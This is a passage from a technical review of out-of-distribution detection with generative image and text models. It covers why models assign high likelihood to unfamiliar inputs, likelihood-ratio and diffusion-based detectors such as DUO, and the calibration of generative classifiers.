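The first and third rows are impressive for a method that needs no examples of unfamiliar images, but the comparison favours it. With two thresholds, many pairs give the same rate of false alarms, and the AUROC here uses whichever pair catches the most unfamiliar images. One threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect, so the pair can never score worse than likelihood alone. Low dimension is also nearly the same thing as simplicity in an image, so the test may work mainly by rejecting unusually simple images. The modest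 result on faces would fit that explanation.

### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang and colleagues think Bishop's rule of treating low-density inputs as unfamiliar is sound and the models are at fault. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples, so a house number's true density under that distribution should be zero.

A very small error in a model can give unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones, divided evenly. Each unfamiliar image now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar image. The model's average log-likelihood on familiar data has dropped by only 0.01 nats. If there were 100 unfamiliar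 images instead of 10,000, a drop of 0.0001 nats would be enough to produce the same result.

The effect looks far more extreme in the Glow figures. A model could put a millionth of its probability on house numbers and spread it over them as well as the Glow trained on SVHN does. The small share would lower each house number's log-likelihood by about 20 bits, while their lower entropy would raise it by some 4,300. The model's log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 would fall by a millionth of a nat per image, which is far too little to measure. The actual lead of about 3,300 bits would require only one part in $10^{307}$ of the probability, so it is unsurprising that Glow never generates a house number.

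Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because a model gives even its own samples, which follow its distribution exactly, a lower likelihood than it gives the unfamiliar images. But Zhang and colleagues would also expect this result. In their example, almost every sample is a familiar image, and every familiar image is less probable than every unfamiliar one. Kamkari and colleagues also write that a good model can be wrong in a region of small volume, so the two papers disagree mainly over whether to call that a poor fit.

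A more direct argument that the high likelihood is an error is that training can remove it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows, and Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, to assign lower density to particular unfamiliar images, and the likelihood of familiar images stayed high. However, if the region containing those unfamiliar images holds so little probability, removing that probability would barely affect the likelihood of familiar images even if the original density had been correct. The experiments therefore show that the training data hardly constrain the density of house numbers, but not what that density should be.

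Wang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 images generated by a variational autoencoder, whose log-density they could bound from below. They made unfamiliar images by setting half of the autoencoder's hidden code to zero, which should give a higher density than usual. Both models gave these images higher likelihoods, but the energy-based model separated them from the familiar images much less clearly than the autoencoder did. Energy-based models had earned praise for giving house numbers low likelihood. This result suggests that such models can also assign likelihoods that are too low, so a low likelihood for unfamiliar images doesn't prove that a model estimates density better.

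### Density depends on the coordinates

The dependence of density on coordinates is also Le Lan and Dinh's objection to the rule itself, however good the model. For a single number $x$ and a reversible function $f$, the new density is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\left|f'(x)\right|}$$

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and the probability density of the side length $x$ is $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 metres and 0.2 at 0.1 metres, so a minimum density of 1 rejects the small cubes. If we describe the same cubes by their volume, $x^3$, the density becomes $2x/(3x^2) = 2/(3x)$, which is 0.74 for the large cubes and 6.7 for the small ones. The same threshold now rejects the large cubes, even though the factory's output hasn't changed.

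A change of coordinates can produce any ranking of inputs by density. For a score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive minimum, the coordinate $f(x) = \int_0^x p(u)/s(u)\,du$ has slope $p(x)/s(x)$, so the density in the new coordinate is exactly $s(x)$. Requiring the data to follow a standard Gaussian in the new coordinates, as flows do, doesn't solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps the densities of any two chosen points, such as a typical and an atypical one, and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

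They also give an example with ordinary pixel values. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the blacks are spread over 1,000 times the volume of the white, so black and white have the same density. The density rule rejects only the grey, which a person can hardly tell from black.

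In the entropy identity, a change of coordinates alters the entropy $H(q)$ but not the divergence between $q$ and $p$, which measures how poorly the model fits the house numbers. Their likelihood advantage therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues reply that changing coordinates leaves zero density at zero, so an impossible image can never have a higher density than a possible one. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes every image possible. That is true, but noise alone can't give house numbers a higher density than photographs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step, and every clean photograph differs from some house number by about 30 steps per value. The noise's log density at that house number would then be about 1.4 million nats below its peak, while the gaps at issue are only a few thousand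 nats.

The objection is also weaker for models such as PixelCNN that give each image a probability, since renaming the images doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of how finely to divide the values then creates a similar problem. But their argument doesn't imply that smooth images in particular will get the highest likelihood.

### Which explanations conflict?

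Low entropy, a small typical set and a low dimension all describe how a region can combine high density with little probability. The work on flows adds that house numbers fall into such a region because they obey, unusually well, the local rules that models learn from photographs. The fully connected Glow shows that this reason matters, because changing the architecture reversed the usual result for clothes and digits even though their entropies hadn't changed.

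Researchers disagree about what density a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give to images of house numbers. In the account based on typical sets, the density could still be high. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be zero, and Kamkari and colleagues agree that the two kinds of image probably don't overlap. Zero density seems more plausible for house numbers, but nobody can confirm this from the photographs, because their true density is unknown.

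An artificial dataset could show whether model error alone is enough to give unfamiliar inputs high likelihood. A program could generate textured scenes, but never digits, from a known density, and researchers could train several architectures on increasingly large sets of its images. Any high density a model assigned to digits would then be an error by construction. If this error shrank as the training set grew, the cause would be a shortage of data. If it persisted while the fit to the scenes approached the known optimum, and differed between architectures, the density of unfamiliar images would mostly reflect the design of the network. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but they chose unfamiliar images to which the true model does assign high density.

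## Which scores detect unfamiliar inputs, and do they beat discriminative ones?

A likelihood is easier to interpret when there is a second one to compare it with. Let $p$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $q$ the distribution of unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score catches more unfamiliar inputs at a given rate of false alarms than the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply to the ratio.

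But nobody knows $q$ in advance. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that Bishop's rule, which uses only $p(x)$, is optimal if $q$ is uniform. Images of house numbers are far from uniform, because they cluster among the smooth images that get the highest density.

### Comparing two likelihoods

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put a background model in place of the unknown $q$. The background model should capture general statistics, such as how often neighbouring pixels match, but not the content that sets the training images apart. The score is

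$$\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

and a low value marks the input as unfamiliar. If both models predict the low-level detail equally well, its contribution cancels, much as $\log p(x)$ cancels when a generative classifier compares labels.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used an ordinary image compressor to help detect unfamiliar inputs. A compressor that stores $x$ in $L(x)$ bits acts like a model that gives $x$ a probability of about $2^{-L(x)}$. Their score is $-\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the generative model's probability for $x$. A high score marks the input as unfamiliar.

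The first row of this example uses Glow's average scores after training on CIFAR-10, converted to bits per image. The other figures are invented:

| | CIFAR-10 photograph | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Bits under the model | 10,640 | 7,340 |
| Bits under the background model | 10,940 | 7,360 |
| Bits in the compressed file | 16,000 | 11,500 |
| Saving over the background model | 300 | 20 |
| Saving over the compressor | 5,360 | 4,160 |

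The likelihood alone ranks the images wrongly, but both comparisons rank them correctly because what the model learned from CIFAR-10 saves many more bits on the photograph.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from the compression method when it was applied to diffusion models on twelve pairs of datasets. The average AUROC was 0.576, against 0.584 for the uncorrected likelihood. But the correction changed no pair's AUROC by more than 0.02. Subtracting thousands of bits should raise or lower AUROC by much more, so the compressed length probably had too little weight in this version. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method.

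### The likelihood of a classifier's features

Järve and colleagues suspected that the problem was computing likelihoods on pixels, not likelihood itself. They took ResNet-18 classifiers from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, and recorded the features each network computes just before it chooses a label. Then they trained a diffusion model on these features and used the probability-flow ODE to calculate the log-likelihood of each test image's features.

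Another score closely resembles a diffusion classifier. It takes the ResNet's five most likely classes, measures the denoising error under each at the highest noise level, and converts the errors into probabilities. If even the highest probability is low, the image counts as unfamiliar.

The next table compares the two scores with two discriminative ones. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to similar training images, and the largest-logit score is the classifier's highest output before normalization. "Near" means similar images, such as CIFAR-100 for a model of CIFAR-10, and "far" means very different ones, such as digits or textures. The figures are average AUROCs:

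| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Denoising error, five classes | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Largest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.811 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.911 |

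With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the likelihood computed on features detects images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. Kamkari and colleagues tested a flow on pixels with the same pair of datasets, and its AUROC was 0.063. Much of the failure therefore comes from working in pixel space, at least for this pair.

But the ResNet learned its features from labels, which taught it to keep information about objects and discard much of the rest, so the experiment doesn't show that likelihood would work in a feature space learned without labels. It also leaves some doubt about likelihood itself, because the near score on ImageNet-200 was barely better than guessing. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.709 there, and Järve and colleagues suspect their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained.

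They also conclude that better density estimators are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though their results don't consistently show this. The diffusion model beat the simple estimators on both CIFAR datasets, but among the simple ones, a single Gaussian beat a more flexible mixture of Gaussians on CIFAR-10.

### Why denoising error can point the wrong way

A diffusion model's denoising error can also serve as a label-free score, because the model should restore familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. DDPM-OOD, a detector from 2023, measures this error at several noise levels and combines it with a perceptual similarity metric.

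Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, work out when the expectation fails. Let $D_p$ be the ideal denoiser for familiar images and $D_q$ the ideal denoiser for unfamiliar ones, and let $e(D, q)$ be the average squared error of a denoiser $D$ on images from $q$. At any noise level,

$$e(D_p, q) - e(D_p, p) = \left[e(D_q, q) - e(D_p, p)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\left\|D_p(x_t) - D_q(x_t)\right\|^2$$

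The left side is the gap that a detector relies on. The bracket compares how hard the two datasets are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. The last term is the mismatch between the two denoisers on unfamiliar images, and it is never negative. (The equation follows because the errors of $D_q$ average to zero for any given noisy image, so the cross term vanishes.)

Suppose the ideal denoiser for photographs has an error of 100 on photographs, the ideal denoiser for house numbers has an error of 60 on house numbers, and the mismatch from using the photograph denoiser on house numbers adds 15. The photograph denoiser's error on house numbers is then $60 + 15 = 75$, which is lower than its error on the photographs it learned from. The entropy identity for likelihoods also has one term for how easy the data is and another for the misfit.

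Javid and colleagues measured both terms for house numbers, using an extra denoiser trained on SVHN. With models of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage, so the unfamiliar images still had lower error. Trained networks only approximate the ideal denoisers, but the two estimated terms added up to within 8.3% of the observed gap.

This contradicts the *EigenScore* paper's claim that a denoiser's error is always larger, on average, on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Shoushtari and colleagues prove only that $D_p$ does worse than $D_q$ on images from $q$. A detector instead compares one denoiser's errors on two kinds of image, which the proof doesn't cover.

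### Sensitivity and the path to noise

EigenScore itself is a measure of the denoiser's uncertainty. Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image, and the score measures how widely they vary. If $x_t = x + \sigma z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, an identity connects this variation to the denoiser's derivative:

$$\operatorname{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma^2\, \frac{\partial D_p(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

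The more uncertain the denoiser is, the more its output changes when the noisy image changes slightly. Shoushtari and colleagues find the directions in which the output changes most and add up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance. They use moderate noise levels because the eigenvalues separate familiar from unfamiliar images less well under very heavy noise.

However, their reported average of 0.869 over twelve dataset pairs is flawed because they chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation sets that included 500 unfamiliar images. With the same settings for every pair, the average was 0.834. For CIFAR-100 against celebrity faces, it fell from 0.700 to 0.448, which is worse than guessing.

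DiffPath (2024) follows an image along the probability-flow path to noise and measures how fast the image changes and how sharply the path bends. It fits a simple density estimate to these measurements for familiar images, then uses it to flag images with unusual paths. The diffusion model doesn't need to have been trained on the familiar images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to medical images, using only five steps along the path. On the four datasets with results for every method, the path score had an average AUROC of 0.81 on classes left out of training and 0.98 on images from other datasets. Glow's likelihood averaged 0.54 and 0.38, and a reconstruction method averaged 0.76 and 0.81. An energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers did about as well as the path score, averaging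 0.80 and 0.98.

The results still depend on the diffusion model's training data. On left-out classes of blood cells, a model trained on tissue slides scored 0.896, slightly higher than one trained on blood cells, while one trained on ImageNet scored 0.597.

DUO, the detector that Javid and colleagues propose, combines denoising error with sensitivity inside the network:

1. Add noise to the image, run the denoiser and record its squared error.
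2. Nudge the noisy image in 32 random directions and record how one of the network's intermediate layers responds.
3. Add up the three largest eigenvalues of these responses' covariance.
4. Standardize the error and the sensitivity using 500 familiar images, and take a weighted average.

To choose the layer and weight, Javid and colleagues need stand-ins for unfamiliar images, so they use rotated and flipped copies of the familiar ones. For CIFAR-10, this gives the denoising error a weight of only 0.21.

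A denoiser's sensitivity to small changes in its input can detect unfamiliar data where its error fails. Suppose, as a simple model, that familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. Heavy noise obscures which sheet an input came from, so the denoiser outputs a point near the middle. Unfamiliar inputs are already there, so their error is lower. But a small change in the input shifts the output most in the middle, so their sensitivity is higher.

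### Results by dataset pair

These are the AUROCs that Javid and colleagues report, with the familiar dataset named first:

| Familiar, unfamiliar | Diffusion likelihood | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.507 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.753 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
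| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.963 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
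| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.660 | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.636 | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

DUO has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. Each test used 500 images of each kind, so the sampling error is around 0.01 to 0.02 on the harder pairs, and the small gaps between DUO and EigenScore on the two CIFAR datasets don't show which is better. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar data, DUO is weak at detecting CIFAR-10 images and close to chance at detecting faces.

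The likelihood column is hard to reconcile with other work. It reports 0.635 with SVHN as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, while Kamkari and colleagues' diffusion model scored 0.996 on the same pair. The column is therefore a poor guide to how well diffusion likelihoods can detect unfamiliar inputs.

The differences between methods grow on larger images. With ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels as the familiar data, DDPM-OOD scored 0.208 on house numbers, so it usually ranked them as more familiar than ImageNet photographs. DUO scored 0.952. Choosing DUO's layer and noise levels with real unfamiliar images instead of the rotated copies raised its average over the twelve pairs from 0.897 to 0.920, so the copies are a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

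### Discriminative detectors on the same data

Detectors built on an ordinary classifier use either its features or its logits. Feature methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, is the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction. Using it amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each class, which is a simple density model of the features.

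Logit methods flag an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is low. The energy score uses $\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$, where $f_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$. This quantity tracks the log-density of the input in a joint energy-based model, but it need not in an ordinary classifier.

The methods differ in what they are allowed to see:

| Method | Labels | Examples of outliers |
|---|---|---|
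| Background model, compression | No | Not required |
| DDPM-OOD, DiffPath, DUO | No | No |
| EigenScore, as first reported | No | Yes, to choose settings |
| Feature likelihood | Yes, through the classifier | No |
| Nearest neighbour, Mahalanobis, energy | Yes | No |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | Yes, in training |

CIFAR-10 allows a rough comparison, because Järve and colleagues and Javid and colleagues tested several of the same unfamiliar datasets. ViM, in the third column, is a discriminative method that combines features with logits:

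| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbour | ViM | Feature likelihood | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.897 | 0.878 | 0.865 | 0.876 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| SVHN | 0.927 | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.986 |
| Textures | 0.932 | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.947 |

DUO is competitive here without using any labels, and it leads on two of the four datasets. The test images and their preparation differ between the studies, so only the larger gaps are meaningful. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DUO trails, averaging 0.756 over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.802 for the nearest-neighbour method and 0.811 for the largest logit. Diffusion-based scores now match discriminative ones on some benchmarks but don't generally beat them, and the most successful diffusion-based score isn't a likelihood.

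### Are all these methods asking the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't fix the underlying problem, which is that feature and logit methods don't test whether an input comes from another distribution. Feature methods test whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit methods test whether its label is uncertain.

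The simplest example for feature-based scores is a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It never had to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, so dogs overlapped with cats in its feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

They estimated the limit of any such method by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could never do. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes missing from standard ImageNet, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest DINOv2 model. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this isn't strictly a limit. They found that keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset hurt with others, so nobody could choose them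 in advance.

Logit scores can make familiar images look unfamiliar and unfamiliar ones look familiar. Classifiers are unsure about photographs that show several objects, even when the photographs are familiar, and the scores barely separated these from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of around 0.6. Classifiers also often gave confident labels to unfamiliar striped textures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, four logit scores, including energy, accepted between 77% and 82% of ImageNet-OOD as familiar with a ResNet-50, and between 45% and 56% with the largest DINOv2.

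Showing the classifier outliers during training helps only partly. Outlier exposure, which trains it to make low-confidence predictions on them, improved detection on most datasets but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten points on altered images of familiar classes, which a good classifier should still recognize. Adding an explicit "other" class worked when the test outliers resembled the training ones. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as outliers detected bottles and cans but failed on hamsters and mice, which resembled its familiar class of porcupines.

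Li and colleagues argue against density methods because detection depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and $p(x)$ is only its denominator. Suppose familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Thresholding the exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855, while thresholding the density from a badly wrong model, whose mean lies far below zero, gives 0.921.

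The wrong model has the higher AUROC because it ranks inputs from left to right, as the true ratio does. If the unfamiliar data had mean −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct density's would still be 0.855. The best score therefore depends on the distribution of the unfamiliar data, and the example does not justify using a bad density model when that distribution is unknown.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved at every step. DiT's denoising error detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which DiT could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them. The decomposition of the error gap predicts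 this failure for images that are easy to denoise.

A density can also be accurate but at the wrong level of detail. If a training set is half dogs of 1,000 breeds and half cats of 10 breeds, a model that learns how common each breed is will give a typical dog a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat, although both animals are equally familiar. Whether a new breed of dog should count as unfamiliar depends on what the detector is for, and no model can learn that from the images alone.

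Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Any such estimate needs an assumption about the other distribution, whether that assumption comes from a background model, a compressor or a set of rotated photographs.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The logit scores missed 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI, a dataset of image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so a classifier that handles captions well need not reject them. QNLI, a dataset built from questions about Wikipedia, is a better test. The scores missed 83% to 88% of its examples according to the paper's table, but more than 92% according to its text.

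A generative language model offers a likelihood instead, usually expressed as perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by $N$ stops long texts from looking unfamiliar just because they are long. Like image likelihoods, perplexity still depends on how predictable an input is as well as how familiar it is. A nursery rhyme or a repeated phrase can have low perplexity under a model fine-tuned on medical notes.

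The remedy is again a ratio, and with language models the background model often already exists. A fine-tuned model started as a general base model, so one can compare the two:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)\right]$$

Suppose a medical note has a perplexity of 12 under the fine-tuned model and 30 under the base model, while a nursery rhyme has perplexities of 5 and 4. Fine-tuning raised the note's log-likelihood by $\ln(30/12) = 0.92$ nats per token and lowered the rhyme's by $\ln(5/4) = 0.22$, so the likelihood ratio correctly ranks the note as more familiar. Perplexity alone would rank the rhyme as more familiar. Both models split text into the same tokens, and whatever makes the rhyme easy for both cancels in the ratio.

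The ratio measures the effect of fine-tuning, which may extend beyond the topic. If the model mainly learned the layout and abbreviations of medical notes, fine-tuning would raise the likelihood of a veterinary note in the same style almost as much, and the ratio would wrongly mark it as familiar.

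## Can a generative classifier's confidence be trusted?

Classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs, so a user needs to know how far to trust each answer, which the posterior should indicate. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration requires the gaps between the class scores to be the right size, while picking the right label only requires the right class to score highest. A generative classifier computes each gap by subtracting one very large number from another.

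### Ten bits out of 37,000

Naming one of 1,000 equally common classes takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so encoding it at 3 bits per dimension takes about 37,000 bits. The label's 10 bits are less than 0.03% of that.

Suppose a model's log-likelihood for an image is off by 0.1%, or 37 bits. If the error is the same under every label, it cancels and the posterior is exact. If it affects only one label, it changes that label's odds by a factor of $2^{37}$, or about 140 billion.

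When the classes are very different, a 37-bit error may not change the predicted label. A photograph of a Samoyed might be 200 bits less probable under the label "lorry" than under "Samoyed", which is far more than the error. But it might be only 3 bits less probable under "Great Pyrenees", which would justify 89% confidence in "Samoyed". The error would then make the classifier almost certain of one breed or the other, depending on the error's sign.

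### What likelihood training rewards

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that training does little to remove such errors. A model that ignores the label and gives all ten classes equal probability loses only 2.3 nats of log-likelihood, or about 0.001 bits per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image. A tiny improvement in modelling texture raises the likelihood by more than this.

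Their experiments used a version of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class. When trained on CIFAR-10 for likelihood alone, it reached 56.8% accuracy and 3.47 bits per dimension. The best version with an added classification loss reached 84.0% accuracy, but its likelihood worsened to 3.53 bits per dimension, a difference of roughly 180 bits per image. The label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so choosing between the two models by likelihood alone would select the much worse classifier.

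A generative classifier can be confident in a label even if a wrong label would barely lower the image's log-likelihood. With ten classes, a log-likelihood lead of 13.8 nats over every other class gives a posterior of 99.999%. (The paper gives the lead as about 6, which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms.) The log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images are in the thousands of nats and differ between images by far more than 13.8 nats, so a wrong label doesn't make an image's likelihood unusually low.

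Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes, moving gradually from one to the other:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha\, x_1 + (1-\alpha)\, x_0$$

A blend of two digits is usually not a digit, and the model trained on MNIST gave such blends low likelihood. Every blend passed the threshold for a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same threshold rejected about a fifth of real test photographs. The blends were slightly more probable on average than the photographs. Blending lowers contrast and blurs detail, so the general tendency of these models to give simple images higher likelihood may explain this.

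To find out what makes CIFAR-10 harder, researchers put MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits with 98% accuracy, but blends of these images now had high likelihood, as blends of photographs did. The failure can therefore occur even when the classes are easy to tell apart, simply because most of the information in an image has nothing to do with its label.

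Another of their constructions shows that a nearly perfect density model can also be confidently wrong. Nearly all inputs of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and nearly all inputs of class B lie far away. A tiny share of each class lies inside the ball. The model is perfect for B, but it spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. In high dimensions this error is tiny, because the shell contains almost all of their combined volume.

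For example, suppose the data has 3,072 dimensions and the shell's thickness is 1% of the ball's radius. Suppose also that the ball contains one in a million of A's inputs and one in a billion of B's. The model's average log-likelihood for A is then less than 0.00002 nats below the best possible. Inside the ball, the true odds are 1,000 to one for A, but the model's are about 19,000 to one for B. An attacker can move an input from the shell into the ball with a small change. The model then confidently gives the wrong label, and $p(x)$ rises, so a density threshold does not flag the input.

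### Counting the same evidence many times

A generative classifier can also be overconfident because it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose each of 200 words in a review favours "positive" by 0.05 nats. If the words are independent given the label, the total is 10 nats, which gives a posterior of 99.995%. But if the words come in groups of ten that all repeat the same information, the correct total is 1 nat, which gives a posterior of 73%. Naive Bayes makes this mistake because it assumes that words are independent given the label. Neighbouring pixels share even more information than words do.

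An autoregressive model can avoid the mistake, because it predicts each token from the ones before it. Once the opening has made clear that a review is positive, later praise should be about equally predictable under both labels. But the network has to learn this very precisely, because an excess of only 0.01 nats per token in the log-likelihood difference between the labels adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

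If the model overcounts everything by the same factor, temperature scaling can correct it. This method divides all the log-scores by a number $T$, fitted on labelled examples, before turning them into probabilities. In the review example, $T = 10$ would give the right probabilities. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, and it can't correct an error that affects only some classes.

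### Is a softmax over denoising errors a posterior?

Researchers usually get probabilities from a diffusion classifier by putting the negative denoising errors through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the total. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) works out when this gives the true posterior. If the network predicts the noise as well as possible and the errors have the weights from the ELBO, the weighted error differs from the negative log-likelihood only by a constant that is the same for every image and class, so it cancels in the softmax.

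The paper also corrects a detail in the original derivation of the diffusion classifier. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues dropped the term for the last denoising step because they assumed it was small. The term can be very large. For example, the paper's formula gives about 52,000 nats for 16,384 values and a first noise variance of 0.0001. Dropping the term is harmless only because it hardly depends on the image or the class.

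Real networks don't predict the noise perfectly, and then the ELBO can fall short of the log-likelihood by different amounts for different classes. Writing $g_y$ for the gap under label $y$,

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid y_1)}{p(x \mid y_2)} = \left(\mathrm{ELBO}_1 - \mathrm{ELBO}_2\right) + \left(g_1 - g_2\right)$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the first has an ELBO 3 nats higher than the second. The ELBO is 10 nats below the true log-likelihood for the first class and 15 nats below it for the second. A softmax over the ELBOs gives the first class a probability of 95%, but a softmax over the model's actual log-likelihoods gives the second class 88%.

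The argument for a true posterior requires the ELBO's weights, but these lowered DiT's accuracy, so researchers often use equal weights instead. They also choose the overall scale of the errors, which affects the confidence but not the predicted class. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) divides the weighted errors by the number of values in the image as well as the number of noise levels. With 3,072 values, the first division alone reduces a lead of 10 nats to 0.003, and a posterior of 99.995% to 50.08%.

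Random noise in the estimate can also look like confidence. If a limited number of draws leaves a standard error of 5 nats in the log-likelihood difference between two classes, the classifier will often assign one of them a probability of 99% or more even when the two are actually tied.

A recent experiment on ImageNet suggests how large these errors are. In *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026) used a flow-matching model to estimate $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$, the amount by which the correct label raises an image's log-likelihood. To give more weight to images that fit their class especially well, they raised the ratio $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$ to a chosen power. A few images in a class then had nearly all of the total weight, and most of the other weights rounded to zero, so they had to apply a temperature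 and cap the largest weights.

By Bayes' rule, the quantity they estimated equals $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$, so with 1,000 equally common classes it can't exceed 6.9 nats. Images that the model recognizes with confidence should all be close to that limit, so they should get similar weights. The extreme concentration of the weights therefore suggests that the estimates don't behave like log-posteriors. Falkiewicz and colleagues point out that an error of $\epsilon$ nats in the estimate multiplies the weight by a power of $e^{\epsilon}$. In a classifier, the same error would multiply the odds by $e^{\epsilon}$.

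### What do measurements of calibration show?

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the version that *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) uses, one sorts the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

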